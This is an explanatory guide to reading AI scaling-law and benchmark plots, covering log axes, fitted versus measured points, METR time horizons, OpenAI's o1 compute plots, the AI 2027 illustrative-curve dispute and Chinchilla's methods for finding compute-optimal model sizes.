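# How to read AI scaling-law and benchmark plots: fitted trends and measured data

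## What scaling-law and benchmark plots are

A scaling-law plot shows how the performance of AI models changes as developers give them more computing power, data or adjustable parameters. A benchmark plot shows models' scores on a test, usually plotted against their release dates. Both appear in research papers, company announcements and newspapers. Both tend to mix measured results with calculations based on them, such as averages, smoothed curves, fitted lines and forecasts, and the two can look much alike.

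### Training runs, compute and loss

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers it contains. Developers set these numbers in a training run. The model processes a large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable.

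Loss measures how badly the model's predictions miss. At each position in a text, the score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half scores 0.69, and one hundredth scores 4.61. The loss is the average of these scores over a large amount of text, and lower is better. It cannot reach zero, because no predictor could predict every next word of human writing correctly. The lower limit it approaches is called the irreducible loss, or floor.

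Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. Researchers usually estimate it from a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore uses C ≈ 6ND. DeepMind's Chinchilla, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A dot's position on the compute axis is therefore usually an estimate, even where its height is a measured loss.

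A typical scaling-law plot has loss on the vertical axis and compute, model size or dataset size on the horizontal axis, with a dot or a curve for each training run. The scaling law is the formula for the line that passes through or near these dots or curves. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 papers and found that model size and dataset size were the most common variables on the horizontal axis.

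### Benchmarks and capability plots

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, for example, consists of exam-style questions in 57 academic subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% across the subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters.

Other benchmarks test whether a model can complete pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a model software tools and has it attempt programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR scores them against preset criteria for success.

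A capability plot puts a benchmark result on the vertical axis and release date, training compute or cost on the horizontal one. Its dots are the models that companies chose to release and testers found time to test, whereas in a scaling-law study one team usually trains a whole family of models to a common recipe. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Models improve because developers use more compute and find better methods, and a plot against release date doesn't separate these causes.

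### Logarithmic axes

Each step on a linear axis adds the same amount (10, 20, 30), while each step on a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same amount (10, 100, 1,000). AI plots often use log axes because the quantities cover very large ranges. In One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, the price of one correct answer on a hard science exam falls from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop. On a linear axis that fits the old price, the new one would look like zero.

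Log axes also turn power laws into straight lines. A power law has the form y = a·xᵇ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, a straight line with slope b. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss of models trained on ample data as L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, so plotting L against N with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line with slope −0.076.

| Parameters (N) | Loss from the formula | Drop from the row above | Ratio to the row above |
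|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | – | – |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

With a linear loss axis, each tenfold increase in size brings a smaller gain, so the curve flattens. With two log axes, the points form a straight line because the ratio between successive losses is a constant 0.84. The same four numbers therefore suggest that progress is running out or that it is steady, depending on the axes.

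This formula has no floor. If a scaling law includes one, the line bends again as the loss approaches it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) plots excess loss, meaning loss minus the floor, to make the line nearly straight. The floor comes from a fit, not from direct observation, so each dot on an excess-loss plot is a measured loss minus an estimated floor.

Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles in equal intervals of time, needs only one log axis to appear as a straight line. METR's time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A horizon of 10 minutes growing at that rate reaches 20 minutes after 7 months, 40 after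 14 and 80 after 21. Those values lie on a straight line when plotted on a log vertical axis against ordinary dates, and the line's steepness gives the doubling time.

The same compression makes uncertainty look smaller. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That interval fills 56% of the height of a linear axis running from 0 to 1,000 minutes, but 21% of a log axis from 1 to 1,000 minutes, and even less of a log axis that starts at one second. The next model in the series, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its interval, read off METR's chart, as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 13 times the lower, but the interval is a fairly short bar on a log axis that covers a wide range.

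Equal distances on a log axis represent equal ratios, but not necessarily equal steps in other quantities, such as difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and span the same height on the chart.

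### Fits, scatter and intervals

To fit a trend, a researcher picks a formula and uses an algorithm to choose the constants that bring its curve close to the measured points. A residual is the difference between the measured value and the formula's value at one point. If the formula above gives 2.38 for a billion-parameter model and the real run ends at 2.41, the residual is 0.03. Scatter is the spread of the measured values around the trend.

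Some scatter is due to chance. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. That difference would be invisible on most plots, but the curve is so shallow that, at a loss near 2.4, lowering the loss by 0.02 takes about 12% more parameters according to the formula, so a small vertical error on a scaling-law plot corresponds to a much larger horizontal one.

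A confidence interval is a range that reflects a stated source of uncertainty. Analysts often compute it by bootstrap. They randomly sample a new dataset from the original, with replacement, so some items repeat and others drop out, and then redo the whole calculation on it. They do this hundreds or thousands of times and report the range that contains, for example, the middle 95% of the results.

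The uncertainty an interval covers depends on what was resampled. METR resamples tasks, families of related tasks, and individual runs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, fits trend lines to METR's horizons and resamples the AI models instead, 10,000 times. It states that its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. A reader who saw the two sets of bands side by side could easily think they measured the same uncertainty. Neither kind of resampling accounts for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

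Extrapolation means reading a fitted curve beyond the data behind it. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, which is about 91 times longer, or six and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach a working month in just under four years. This is consistent with their statement that the trend would reach month-long tasks within five years if it carried over to real work.

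Scaling laws are sometimes extrapolated far beyond the measured data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one of their curves to models of up to roughly 10 billion parameters, then used it to estimate the ideal amount of training data for a model of 10 trillion parameters (216 trillion tokens). They noted significant uncertainty in extrapolating that far. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found no consensus on how far is too far to extrapolate.

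### From a single outcome to a forecast

Most capability plots show results from some stage in a chain of calculations, and each step loses some information. The chain starts with whether an AI model succeeded or failed on one attempt at a task. Averaging many of these outcomes gives a score. A statistical model converts scores into an index or a time horizon, a line fitted through several horizons gives a trend, and extending that line gives a forecast.

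A benchmark score doesn't show where a model succeeded. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU overall, but it scored above 90% on four subjects and did worse than the older Gopher on four others. A time horizon leaves out more, because it doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The trend line also smooths over the differences between models, and it often excludes models that set no record on release.

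Readers mistake an extrapolation for a forecast when they drop the condition that the trend continues. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends its lines to the dates when the horizon would equal a working day, week, month and year. It labels those dates an extrapolation of what would happen if the trend continued, not a forecast of products being replaced.

A forecast adds judgement to a fitted trend. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast now felt much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

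A published plot may start at any point on this chain. In one METR chart, each dot is a task, coloured by success rate. A bar chart of MMLU results starts at the score. METR's famous chart starts at the horizon, so each dot is the output of a fit, even though it looks like a measurement. Scaling-law plots have similar steps. In the best-known figure from Kaplan and colleagues, the compute axis shows a prediction of the compute the runs would have needed with smaller batches of text, as a footnote explains. The unadjusted data appear in a separate figure many pages later.

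### How the plots gained their influence

Power laws in machine learning are older than large language models. Li and colleagues trace them to a 2001 study by Banko and Brill, in which errors on a word-choice task fell steadily with more data. Kaplan and colleagues put them to practical use with fits covering model size, data and compute. These fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use most of it on size, training a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this conclusion led to large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

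Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, fitted their own curves and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. By their estimate, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too big for its compute budget, and the best size was between 40 and 70 billion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, and it did better on nearly every test. This is about as good as evidence for a fitted curve gets, because they made the prediction before the expensive training run that confirmed it. But they acknowledged that it was only one comparison at large scale.

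Fitted curves have since become a standard planning tool, though outsiders often can't check them. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 stated a quantified law and only 17 released the scores or model checkpoints behind it.

Long-run trend lines for capabilities took longer to develop because, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon ace a benchmark, someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. METR's 2025 chart avoided this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale of human working time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors pore over the chart, and compares it to Moore's law. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that such an influential chart relies on unrealistic tasks and on completion times from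 a small, biased sample of people.

Epoch AI, a research group, instead combines many benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By November 2026, people were using the slope of that index to argue about the future. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and treats it as a sign that time is short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated trend lines greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks an AI can handle.

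By then, METR's own chart had reached the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. Since May 2026, it has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the rest of the title that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

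## Telling measured points, smoothed lines, joined segments and fitted curves apart

Before judging the trend in a plot, a reader has to work out which marks show measured values and which show calculated ones. Five checks, done in this order, are enough to tell them apart in most cases.

1. Read the caption, the legend and the part of the methods that covers the figure. Words such as "fit", "smoothed", "best so far" and "illustrative" refer to quite different lines.
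2. Work out what one dot is. It may be a single run, an average of many attempts, a model's best result out of several settings, or the output of a statistical model, like METR's time horizons.
3. Work out what each line is. One plot can have several lines of different kinds, and a legend that explains one of them may leave out the rest.
4. Find the first and last dots. Wherever a line continues past them it is an extrapolation, even if its colour and thickness stay the same.
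5. Look for a table of the plotted values, or the code that drew the figure.

The shape of a line also gives clues to its kind, and a small invented example is enough to show most of them.

### Six scores drawn in different ways

Suppose a company releases six models at equal intervals, and they score 40, 52, 47, 61, 58 and 70 percent on a benchmark. The table gives these scores and three kinds of line an analyst might plot from them.

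| Release | Measured score | Running record | Three-point average | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | – | 41.7 |
| 2 | 52 | 52 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 47 | 52 | 53.3 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 61 | 61 | 55.3 | 57.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 61 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | – | 67.7 |

The measured scores fall at the third and fifth releases, while the values in the other columns never fall. The arithmetic is right in every column, but a reader who saw only the last three could not tell that two of the company's five upgrades lowered the score.

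Measured points usually sit at irregular heights, each with its own marker and often a model's name. A marker alone doesn't show that a dot is a raw score, but the dot's height sometimes shows that it isn't. A model that takes a 15-question exam once can only score a multiple of about 6.7%, so a dot at 70% on that exam must be an average or a more heavily processed value.

Joined segments change direction only at the dots. If the analyst joins all six scores, the line zigzags and shows both falls, so it is the most faithful of the lines. But between the dots, it doesn't show measured scores. Halfway from the first release to the second, it passes through 46, a score no model got. A segment spanning a year also looks as solid as one between two models released a month apart.

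A running record shows the best score so far, so it rises in steps and never falls, even when newer models score worse. A flat step may mean that nobody released a model, or that several worse ones came out. The record also keeps any lucky result. If chance added five points to the second model's score of 52, the record would still stay at 52 until the fourth release.

Analysts sometimes join the records with sloping lines instead of steps, which readers can easily mistake for joined measurements. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in several ways, including carrying the best score forward day by day and drawing straight lines between consecutive records. It draws the lines because a burst of frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. For the six scores, these lines give 56.5 at the third release, where the model actually scored 47. Epoch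 AI found that its main conclusions held under every version, a check readers should hope to see when an analyst has replaced scores with records.

A moving average is smoother than the dots and misses most of them, but it still wobbles. It often starts late or stops early because the first and last points lack a neighbour on one side. The last three scores, for example, average 63.0. A centred average puts that value at the fifth release, as in the table, while a trailing average puts it at the sixth, 7 points below that release's own score. With a trailing average, the whole curve therefore appears to lag by one release.

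Averaging also turns sudden changes into gradual ones. The scores 40, 40, 40, 70, 70, 70 have a single jump, but their three-point averages climb steadily from 40 to 50, 60 and 70. Researchers often smooth the loss curve of a single training run in the same way, so a short disruption can disappear from the plot.

A fitted curve has a simple shape, passes above some dots and below others, and may extend beyond them at either end. The fitted line in the table is a least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest total of squared residuals. It rises 5.2 points per release, from 41.7 to 67.7, and passes through none of the six scores. The largest residual is 5.1 points, about as much as the line rises in one release. The line summarizes the average pace fairly well within the data, but extending it to a thirteenth release gives a score of 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

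A segmented fit also has kinks, but fewer than there are dots, and like other fits, it generally misses the dots. It helps to check how the analyst chose the breakpoint. With the kink at the second release, the best-fitting pair of lines for the six scores rises 8.2 points per release and then 4.7, so progress appears to slow down. With the kink at the third release, the slopes are 4.2 and then 5.8, so progress appears to speed up. Neither version fits much better than a single straight line, even with an extra slope and a choice of breakpoint. The squared residuals add up to 88 and 91, compared with 94 for the straight line. For its segmented fits, Epoch AI had an algorithm decide whether to include a breakpoint at all, using a criterion that penalises extra constants.

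An illustration's line isn't based on data. Typical signs are a very smooth curve, missing units, and no mention of a formula or of the points used. Careful authors label their illustrations. For example, the first figure in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* shows how computing power for one kind of training might grow, and its caption calls it an illustration of a possible trajectory. Without such a label, an illustration can look exactly like a fit, because an author can also draw an illustrative curve from a formula.

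### Measured dots without a scale: the o1 plots

Even when the dots are real measurements, readers sometimes can't tell what they imply. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It was trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results. The announcement included two scatter plots side by side. Both had accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis was training compute in the left plot and test-time compute, the computing power used while answering, in the right.

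The vertical axis has a well-defined label, "pass@1 accuracy", which is the share of problems solved with one attempt at each. In the text, OpenAI reports that o1 solved an average of 11.1 out of 15 problems on this basis. One attempt at each problem would give a whole number, so the figure must be an average over repeated attempts.

The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, so a reader can see that accuracy rises from left to right, but not how much compute any dot used or how many times more than its neighbour. The caption's description that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute fits the dots, but it leaves out how much more compute the improvement took. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports consistent gains from both in its text, without giving a rate.

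*OpenAI o1 results*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known puzzle benchmark, pointed out that a straight line on a log compute axis means exponentially more compute for each equal gain in accuracy. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford inferred that each compute axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. Such an inference is possible because tick marks on a log axis bunch up before each power of ten, which can reveal the scale even when the numbers have been removed. OpenAI later released a version of the plots with relative compute marked on the axis, which confirmed the range. These relative numbers show the ratio of compute between dots, but not the amount of compute each dot represents.

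Once the range is known, the two plots look less alike. By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that the training slope was almost exactly half the test-time slope, so he concluded that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

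That last figure is sensitive to small errors in reading the plot. A slope of exactly half means 30 points per hundredfold, so 60 points takes four tenfold steps, or 10,000 times the compute. Ord's rounded readings give 33 points per hundredfold, so 60 points takes about 3.6 tenfold steps, or 4,300 times the compute. A difference of 3 percentage points in reading the plot therefore more than doubles the estimated compute. A training plot from OpenAI's launch of o3, the successor to o1, supports the larger number. By Ord's reading, it shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range of compute.

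Other conclusions can't be drawn even with the scale restored. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, compared the test-time plot with brute force, in which a model tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Brute force also gives a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80% on a log axis. Ord guessed that o1 outperforms brute force, but the published dots provide little evidence either way.

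Pairing the plots can also mislead. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* warned that the two compute axes probably cover very different amounts, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training once but not on every answer. Two separate plots also can't show how the two kinds of compute interact. In the discussion under *How well does RL scale*, the forum version of Ord's analysis, one commenter argued that the main benefit of more training is to raise the level at which extra thinking time stops helping. Ord agreed that training lets a model make use of longer reasoning, but replied that developers then have to pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model. A reader would need test-time curves for several amounts of training on one plot to tell how large the effect is.

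### An illustrative curve taken for a forecast: AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, described a simulation that extended METR's trend in time horizons. The scenario's website had a graph showing METR's horizons as dots and a steep, smooth curve that passed near them and continued upwards. According to its caption, each doubling of the horizon gets 15% easier, meaning it takes 15% less time than the one before.

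The curve did not come from the simulation. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) reported that the published code did not contain it, and that one of the scenario's authors had confirmed it was only meant to give a "rough sense" of the model. In the simulation's own version of accelerating growth, each doubling got 10% easier, rather than 15%.

The graph also misplaced its last dot, putting Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. It left out the two earliest models in METR's data, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The authors told titotal that those horizons were too short to be meaningful. This didn't convince titotal, because the graph kept GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds while omitting GPT-3 at 2 seconds, and including the missing dots would have made the curve look worse.

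One warning sign was visible in the plot itself. By titotal's measurement, the curve took roughly 1.5 years to go from 8 seconds to 16, and about one year to go from 16 to 30. The second doubling therefore took about a third less time than the first, a much larger drop than the 15% in the caption. Readers can check any plot with numbered axes in a few minutes by measuring the curve at two or three places and comparing it with its stated rule.

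The authors replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which gives their views as of early December 2025. They agreed that they should have plotted a run of the actual model or made clear that the curve was something else. They had planned to use a real run but ran out of time before the launch. They had also since found a bug in the code that drew the curve. The bug made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself, so the curve matched neither the simulation nor its caption. They apologised and published a revised graph that shows the original curve beside runs of the model.

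They still thought titotal had made too much of it. They argued that the graph's rule was stated, that the graph was never presented as output from the simulation, and that most people who saw it would have taken it as a rough picture of the scenario, as intended. This is a reasonable defence of the graph as an illustration. But two of the authors, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, went on to add newly measured horizons to versions of the graph and present the match as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. The defence is weaker for this use, because new measurements can test a forecast only if the forecast produced the line they are compared with.

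*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* counters that a typical run of the simulation had lower horizons in 2025 than the illustrative curve, so the new models would have landed above a typical run and looked like stronger evidence for fast progress. If so, the mistake made the authors' case look weaker. But readers could not have known this from the published graph, and the authors called the new results only minor evidence, mostly about the speed of doubling and not about whether doublings were getting faster.

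The drawing error also had no effect on the forecast, because the simulation never used that curve. The authors say that fixing a separate bug in the simulation itself moved their median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months.

### When the picture cannot settle it

Some marks are ambiguous even on close inspection. A straight line fitted to two dots passes through both, so it looks the same as a segment joining them. A formula with enough adjustable constants can pass through every dot in a larger set. For instance, a fifth-degree polynomial would pass exactly through all six scores in the invented example. A smooth curve that passes near the dots without touching them could be a fit, a heavily smoothed average or a freehand sketch. A dot showing a model's single score looks the same as one showing the average of 50 scores.

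A table of the plotted values is the most useful thing to request. It should state how the authors obtained each value and how many attempts it averages. For a fitted line, readers can ask for the formula, its constants, the points used and any the authors left out. For a moving average, they need the window size and whether the window is centred or trailing. For a segmented fit, they can ask who or what chose the breakpoint. If an axis has no numbers, a company can often supply relative values without revealing its budget. If a curve runs into the future, readers can ask whether a model produced it and with which settings.

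Authors sometimes answer such questions. After titotal had pressed the *AI 2027* team for a few weeks, one author wrote code to compare the curve with runs of the simulation, then agreed that the curve was not representative. If nobody answers, a reader can try to measure the values from the image, though this introduces errors. Otherwise, it is safest to describe the line as a curve of unknown origin and draw conclusions only from the dots.

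## How training runs become points on a scaling-law plot

A training run produces thousands of loss readings, but a scaling-law plot may show the whole run as one point. To reduce a run to a point, researchers smooth the readings, choose a moment in the run, and decide how to count the model's parameters and compute. A plot of the best model size for each compute budget requires another step, because each point comes from comparing several runs.

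### Smoothing the loss curve

Training software records the loss on each batch of text, or the average over a few batches. Some batches are harder to predict than others, so the curve jitters even while the model steadily improves. A common remedy is the exponential moving average:

sₜ = w·sₜ₋₁ + (1 − w)·xₜ

Here xₜ is the loss recorded at step t, sₜ is the smoothed value, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, has used this formula in its charts to match TensorBoard, another plotting tool. Because the calculation starts from zero, the first values would be too low, so the software divides sₜ by 1 − wᵗ. According to Weights & Biases' *Smooth line plots*, the company's current default is a time-weighted version of the same average.

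A higher weight gives a smoother line, but the line then reflects older data. The last column below assumes that the jitter in one reading is unrelated to the jitter in the next.

| Weight (w) | Share of the newest loss in each value | Average age of the data, in steps | Jitter that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 9 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 19 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 99 | 7% |

While the loss is falling, a smoothed curve runs too high because it includes older, higher values. If the loss drops by 0.001 per step, the curve is 0.019 too high with a smoothing weight of 0.95 and 0.099 too high with a weight of 0.99. For comparison, chance differences between Kaplan's runs were about 0.02. The error is largest early in training, when the loss falls fastest. Redding objects to TensorBoard's smoothing for this reason in *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing*, and shows example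 curves at a weight of 0.95 that are visibly too high.

Averages that also use later readings avoid most of this lag. Weights & Biases offers two, a plain running average and Gaussian smoothing, which gives nearby readings more weight. Hoffmann and colleagues used Gaussian smoothing with a window of 10 steps for the Chinchilla study. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues widened the window as training went on, averaging all readings within 5% of the current step number. At step 4,700, the window covers 235 steps on each side. Their software logged an average over every 20 steps, so they also moved each reading back by 10 steps. This small correction was quite important for matching the loss on held-out text early in training.

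### Choosing a moment in the run

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The simplest choice is to plot only the final checkpoint, but getting several points from one run uses much less compute than training several models, so many researchers also plot earlier checkpoints.

Earlier checkpoints can mislead because of the learning rate, which sets how much the algorithm adjusts the model after each batch. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually for the rest of the run, which reduces the loss. A model 20 billion tokens into a run scheduled for 130 billion still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule ended at 20 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual training. A plot that takes its points from the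 middle of long runs can therefore make short training look less effective than it is.

The effect of adding mid-training checkpoints to a scaling-law fit is hard to predict. Li and colleagues fitted scaling laws to final checkpoints only, then again with mid-training checkpoints added. The added checkpoints sometimes made the results more stable and closer to Chinchilla's, but the effect depended on the researchers' other choices.

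Checkpoints also rarely fall at exactly the compute budget a researcher wants to compare. One model in the study by Porian and colleagues has 108 million parameters and processes 524,288 tokens per step. By the 6ND formula it uses about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per step, so it reaches a budget of 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at about step 4,688. If the software recorded no loss at that step, Porian and colleagues interpolated by drawing a straight line between the logarithms of the two nearest readings. They did not estimate a value if the nearest reading was more than 10% away. In most experiments they avoided interpolation by testing the model on held-out text at the right step. Interpolating over such short gaps adds little error, but the resulting point is still derived rather than measured.

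Researchers also discard some points. Li and colleagues list studies that dropped their smallest models, their early checkpoints, or models that had seen the same data too many times. There are good reasons for this, since a very small or barely trained model may not follow the trend that holds for the rest. But the range of runs kept can determine the fitted optimum. For large budgets, Li and colleagues got an optimum below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. Removing every model larger than about 100 million parameters also shifted the optimum a great deal.

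### Counting parameters and compute

A dot's horizontal position depends on how parameters and compute are counted. A language model's last layer, or head, turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of the parameter count and the compute estimate. By their count, the 108-million-parameter model above has only 76 million parameters, and by step 4,688 it has used 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10¹⁸. The loss is the same, but the dot moves left to a compute value about 30% lower.

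The shift is much larger for small models, because the vocabulary stays the same size while the rest of the model shrinks. The smallest model used by Porian and colleagues has 5.2 million parameters with the head and 0.33 million without it, a factor of about 16. In their largest model, the two counts differ by 8%.

Hoffmann and colleagues counted every parameter and added up the compute operation by operation. They compared their totals with 6ND for six model sizes, and the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.10. The formula is therefore fairly accurate at those sizes, as long as N includes the layers that perform the computation.

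### Approach 1: the lower edge of the training curves

In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find which model size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They called the first method Approach 1.

1. Train models of many sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters. Train each size four times, with schedules whose lengths span a 16-fold range.
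2. Smooth each run's loss curve and interpolate it, so that it gives a loss for any amount of compute up to the end of the run.
3. At each of 1,500 compute values, equally spaced on a log axis, find the run with the lowest loss. Note its model size and the number of tokens it has processed by then.
4. Fit a power law through the 1,500 model sizes, and another through the 1,500 token counts.

When all the curves are on one plot, the losses chosen in step 3 lie along their lower edge, which researchers call the envelope. The power law for model size has the form N ∝ Cᵃ. Approach 1 gave a = 0.50, which yields Chinchilla's 3.2-fold growth in model size for ten times the compute (10^0.50 ≈ 3.2).

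The 1,500 dots are much weaker evidence than 1,500 separate experiments. Neighbouring dots often come from the same run, and the best size at any budget can only be one of the sizes somebody trained, so the dots form flat steps. The method also favours lucky results because it picks the best one at each budget. Every chosen point came from the last 15% of its run, because a run does best for its compute when its learning-rate schedule is nearly finished. The method therefore uses less of each training curve than it appears to.

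The envelope also bent slightly. Lines through its first, middle and last thirds had different slopes, and the change in slope suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be smaller than the single straight line implied. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the bend but did not include it in their fit.

### Approach 2: the bottom of an IsoFLOP curve

Approach 2 fixes the compute first. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each, stopping every run when it had used up the budget. At the lowest budget, a model with 100 million parameters can process 10 billion tokens, one with 400 million can process 2.5 billion, and one with 1.6 billion can process 625 million. The best size lies in between, because a model that is too small can't make good use of all that text and one that is too large gets too little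 text to learn from.

Plotting the final losses of these runs against model size, on a log axis, gives a valley. This is an IsoFLOP curve, meaning a curve of equal compute. The next step is to fit a parabola to the losses:

L = p·(log N)² + q·log N + r

The parabola's lowest point, at log N = −q/(2p), gives the estimated best model size for that budget. Fitting a power law to the estimates from all nine budgets gives the exponent a. Hoffmann and colleagues found a = 0.49, almost the same as with Approach 1.

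On the resulting plot of optimal size against compute, none of the nine dots is a training run. Each is the bottom of a fitted curve, usually at a model size that nobody trained. The line through the dots is thus a fit to the results of other fits. Its smoothness partly reflects the processing, and any error in the parabolas carries over into the line. (The third Chinchilla method skips the parabolas and fits one formula to all the losses together.)

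Porian and colleagues used a variant that shows the uncertainty of each dot. They drew a flexible curve, rather than a parabola, through the losses at each budget. They then repeatedly added random noise to the losses, based on the spread they had seen between runs with different random starting points, and located the minimum each time. The dot is the median of these minima, and its error bar shows their spread. They dropped a budget if more than half of its minima were at the smallest or largest model in the set, because the true minimum might lie outside that range.

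### How the parabola misplaces the optimum

Approach 2 became very popular. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. They tested the method on artificial losses calculated from the Chinchilla formula without noise, so they knew the right answer, and found that its results were still slightly wrong.

A parabola is symmetric, but a real IsoFLOP curve usually isn't. With the published Chinchilla exponents, loss rises a little faster when the model is too small than when it is too large. The best-fitting parabola can't match both sides exactly, so its lowest point shifts towards larger models. The wider the range of model sizes, the more lopsided the curve and the bigger the shift.

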